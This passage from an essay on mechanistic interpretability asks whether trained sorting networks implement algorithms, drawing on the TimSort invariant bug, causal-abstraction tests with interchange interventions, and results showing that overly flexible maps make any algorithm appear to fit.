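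"Pattern" or "association", however, would be too weak. Researchers can write some of these procedures down in five lines or one formula, and the descriptions help predict how changes to the network will affect its behavior. For example, Qi and Zhong made a sorter more accurate by blocking one of the two procedures it seemed to mix. Some procedures also work on lists much longer than those in training, which a memorized table of answers could not do.

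### Real programs have limits too

One reply to the complaint about limits is that no real program sorts lists of every length either. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and the largest number a common 32-bit format can hold is 2,147,483,647. If a merge sort using this format finds the middle of a stretch of the list by adding its first and last positions and halving the sum, it can exceed that limit. For positions 1.5 billion and 2 billion, the sum should be 3.5 billion but wraps round to −794,967,296, so the computed midpoint is negative and isn't a valid position.

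The proof that merge sort works is still correct, because it is about numbers without a size limit. Anyone can work out from the code where the program departs from the proof, and a simple fix is to halve the distance between the two positions and add the result to the first. A network's fixed vocabulary or maximum length is a similar limit, so it seems unfair to refuse to call its learned procedure an "algorithm" for that reason alone.

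Errors inside the permitted range are harder to excuse, but real programs make them too. TimSort is the default sorting method in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. They had already proved versions of counting sort and radix sort correct with KeY, a program for checking proofs about Java code, and chose TimSort as a harder challenge. The proof failed because TimSort contained a bug that could crash the Java version, as de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) report in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*.

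TimSort looks for runs, stretches of the list already in order, and merges them. It records the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. The invariant is that each length is greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. The lengths therefore grow quickly towards the start of the record, so even a very long list needs only a short record. The Java version reserved a fixed amount of space for it.

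But the program checked the invariant only near the end of the record. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, with the newest last. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths now satisfy the invariant, so the program stops checking, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45 and the invariant is still violated. On certain very long lists, enough of these violations build up for the record to outgrow its space, and the program crashes.

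De Gouw and colleagues worked out when this happens and wrote a repaired version that is just as fast. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2019) reports a proof that the repaired version always finishes and never crashes in this or any similar way, but the proof does not show that its output is in order. Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues did prove that Java's other library sort, a version of quicksort, is correct in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017). They also found that a comment in its source code stated a false invariant.

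### Errors with and without a specification

The crash in TimSort and the 5 among the 9s both violate the specification of the task, since a sort should neither crash nor invent items. But TimSort also had a specification for its steps, which included the invariant, so de Gouw and colleagues could find where the program departed from it. Restoring the invariant removed the bug for all lists.

Nobody specified the steps of Qi and Zhong's sorter. The network probably output the 5 because its curve for 9 is slightly uneven, but nobody had intended that curve to be straight. The fₖ formula came after training and describes what training produced.

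The difference is partly a matter of degree. Someone could adopt the formula as a specification, treat the uneven curve as a bug and straighten it by editing the weights. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their networks to remove an error they had found in an extracted program. But retraining changes all the weights, so they had to test the new networks from scratch. Replacing the weights with values computed from the formula would avoid that, but the result would be a program that a person wrote.

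### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

If "algorithm" means a causal model, researchers need a way to check that a network works like the model. The usual theory is *causal abstraction*, which compares the two under matching changes. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, save an internal value, and insert it into a run on another input. They then make the corresponding change in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

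Suppose a network trained to sort has received 10, 15, 4, 9 and has just written 4, so its next output should be 9. In a second run, it has received 12, 30, 20, 40 and has just written 12. We then insert the query vector from the end of the second run into the first. If the network searches for the next larger value, it should write 15, the smallest item above 12. If it tracks its place by counting outputs, it should still write 9, because both runs have produced one output.

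The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. When it is just below 100%, it isn't obvious which algorithm the network runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a network with a single error strictly implements a different algorithm, one that includes the error. By that standard, Qi and Zhong's sorter implements "fₖ with a bump at 5". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example if the system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. Training corrects errors in this way, but the sorter doesn't correct them once training has ended.

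The result also depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write bubble sort as a causal model, with variables for every comparison and for the list after every pass. For 10, 15, 4, 9, the list goes through these stages:

| Stage | List |
|---|---|
| Input | 10, 15, 4, 9 |
| After pass 1 | 10, 4, 9, 15 |
| After pass 2 | 4, 9, 10, 15 |
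| After pass 3 | 4, 9, 10, 15 |

The repeated list shows that sorting is finished. The model needs infinitely many variables to cover lists of every length, and the variables that a short list doesn't use take a special blank value. A test on lists of ten items checks only a small part of this model.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues then simplify the model in stages. They first drop the comparisons and keep the list after each pass. In the simplest version, only the input and the sorted list remain. At that level, bubble sort is no different from selection sort, or from any network that sorts correctly. So the claim that a network implements bubble sort means little unless it includes intermediate states, such as the list 10, 4, 9, 15 after the first pass.

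### When every algorithm fits

Networks rarely store a variable in one place, so researchers often train a map that translates the network's vectors into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and translate back. The simplest maps only rotate the vectors. More complicated maps can find information that a rotation would miss, but they can also perform part of the computation themselves.

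Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without limits on the map, this kind of test cannot tell algorithms apart. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as lists of tokens can.
- Different inputs give different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
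- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, given a suitable map. Roughly speaking, this is because the vectors still identify the input. A complicated enough map can attach the label "10, 4, 9, 15" to the vector for the list 10, 15, 4, 9, and make swaps have the effect they would have in bubble sort. By this test, a network that searches for the next larger value would also be running bubble sort, merge sort and every other correct sorting method.

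The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so the researchers tried to train some for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. With a complicated map, the match was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. The fifth assumption therefore isn't always necessary in practice.

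However, the match was poor when the test sentences used names that hadn't occurred in the map's training. The map had apparently memorized facts about particular names. With a linear map, which is much more limited, the match for the largest model improved during training roughly as the model got better at the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition.

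### Whether prediction can settle it

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep the broad notion of implementation. They argue that, with the right map, one can control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and an artificial map is unlikely to help with that.

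This seems a sensible standard for sorters. A map that makes a network look like bubble sort by recognizing particular lists predicts nothing about any other list. Next-larger-value search does better, because it predicts how the output will change if someone changes the last output. But the name alone also implies success at every gap, which is wrong for all the networks that Gatmiry and colleagues tested. Predicting the failures requires knowing how the scores change with value, so the score table is part of the explanation and not just an implementation detail.

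*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model's vectors differ along one direction between sentences about a man and sentences about a woman, and moving them along another direction changes the next word from "is" to "are". A linear map can link the two directions, so that swapping the subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't normally follow one.

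They found a more worrying case in arithmetic, where the proposed algorithm is the addition method taught in school. For 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a 1 to carry. If a model stores the carry as a variable, inserting "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, this swap worked well when the researchers used a map that added a small linear step to a rotation. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it apparently doesn't need those dimensions to add. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the removal test is strong evidence but not proof.

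A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. This problem affects the evidence for the small sorters less, because researchers read the score tables from the weights without training a map. Gatmiry and colleagues also removed whole attention layers to see which ones the networks needed.

Another approach is to compare networks with each other. Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear function could translate the internal vectors of one hand-coded transformer into those of another. On a scale where 1 means that two procedures are indistinguishable by this measure, the four procedures that begin by sorting averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the two that count. The method therefore clearly separates sorting from counting, and it also finds differences between ways of sorting. It has not yet been shown to do the same for trained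 sorters.

### Four wordings compared

| Wording | What it commits the user to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Exact steps that give the right output for every allowed input of every length | Selection sort, or the fₖ formula |
| Approximate algorithm | A target, and a limit on how far the procedure can be from it | Qi and Zhong's sorter, if someone had established such a limit |
| Algorithm with a stated range of validity | A set of inputs, and evidence that covers it | A swapping network that is correct on all 720 orders of six items |
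| Heuristic | A rule that usually works, without a guarantee | Copying by looking up the last five letters |

Interpretability researchers use "algorithm" in a looser sense, which implies only that a causal model matches the network. This is fine among specialists if the writer also states the model's intermediate variables and the kind of map that relates them to the network. Other readers will probably take the word in the strict sense.

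Calling a learned procedure an "approximate algorithm" can suggest a guarantee it doesn't have. In computer science, an approximation algorithm usually comes with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. There is no such limit for a sorter that returns a 5 in place of a 9. The phrase works better when it describes the steps, as in "the weights approximate the fₖ formula", provided the writer says how closely.

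"Heuristic" is a safe word and often accurate, though it can suggest that nobody knows when the method will fail. For the five-letter lookup, we know quite well that it can fail when the same five letters occur twice.

A stated range is the most informative of the four because the writer has to name the inputs and the evidence, but it also takes the most work. "Correct on all 720 orders of these six numbers" is an exact claim that a complete test supports. "Correct on lists of up to 128 numbers" would usually rest on a sample, and for a trained sorter it would also be incomplete, because the range has to include the gaps between values as well as the length.
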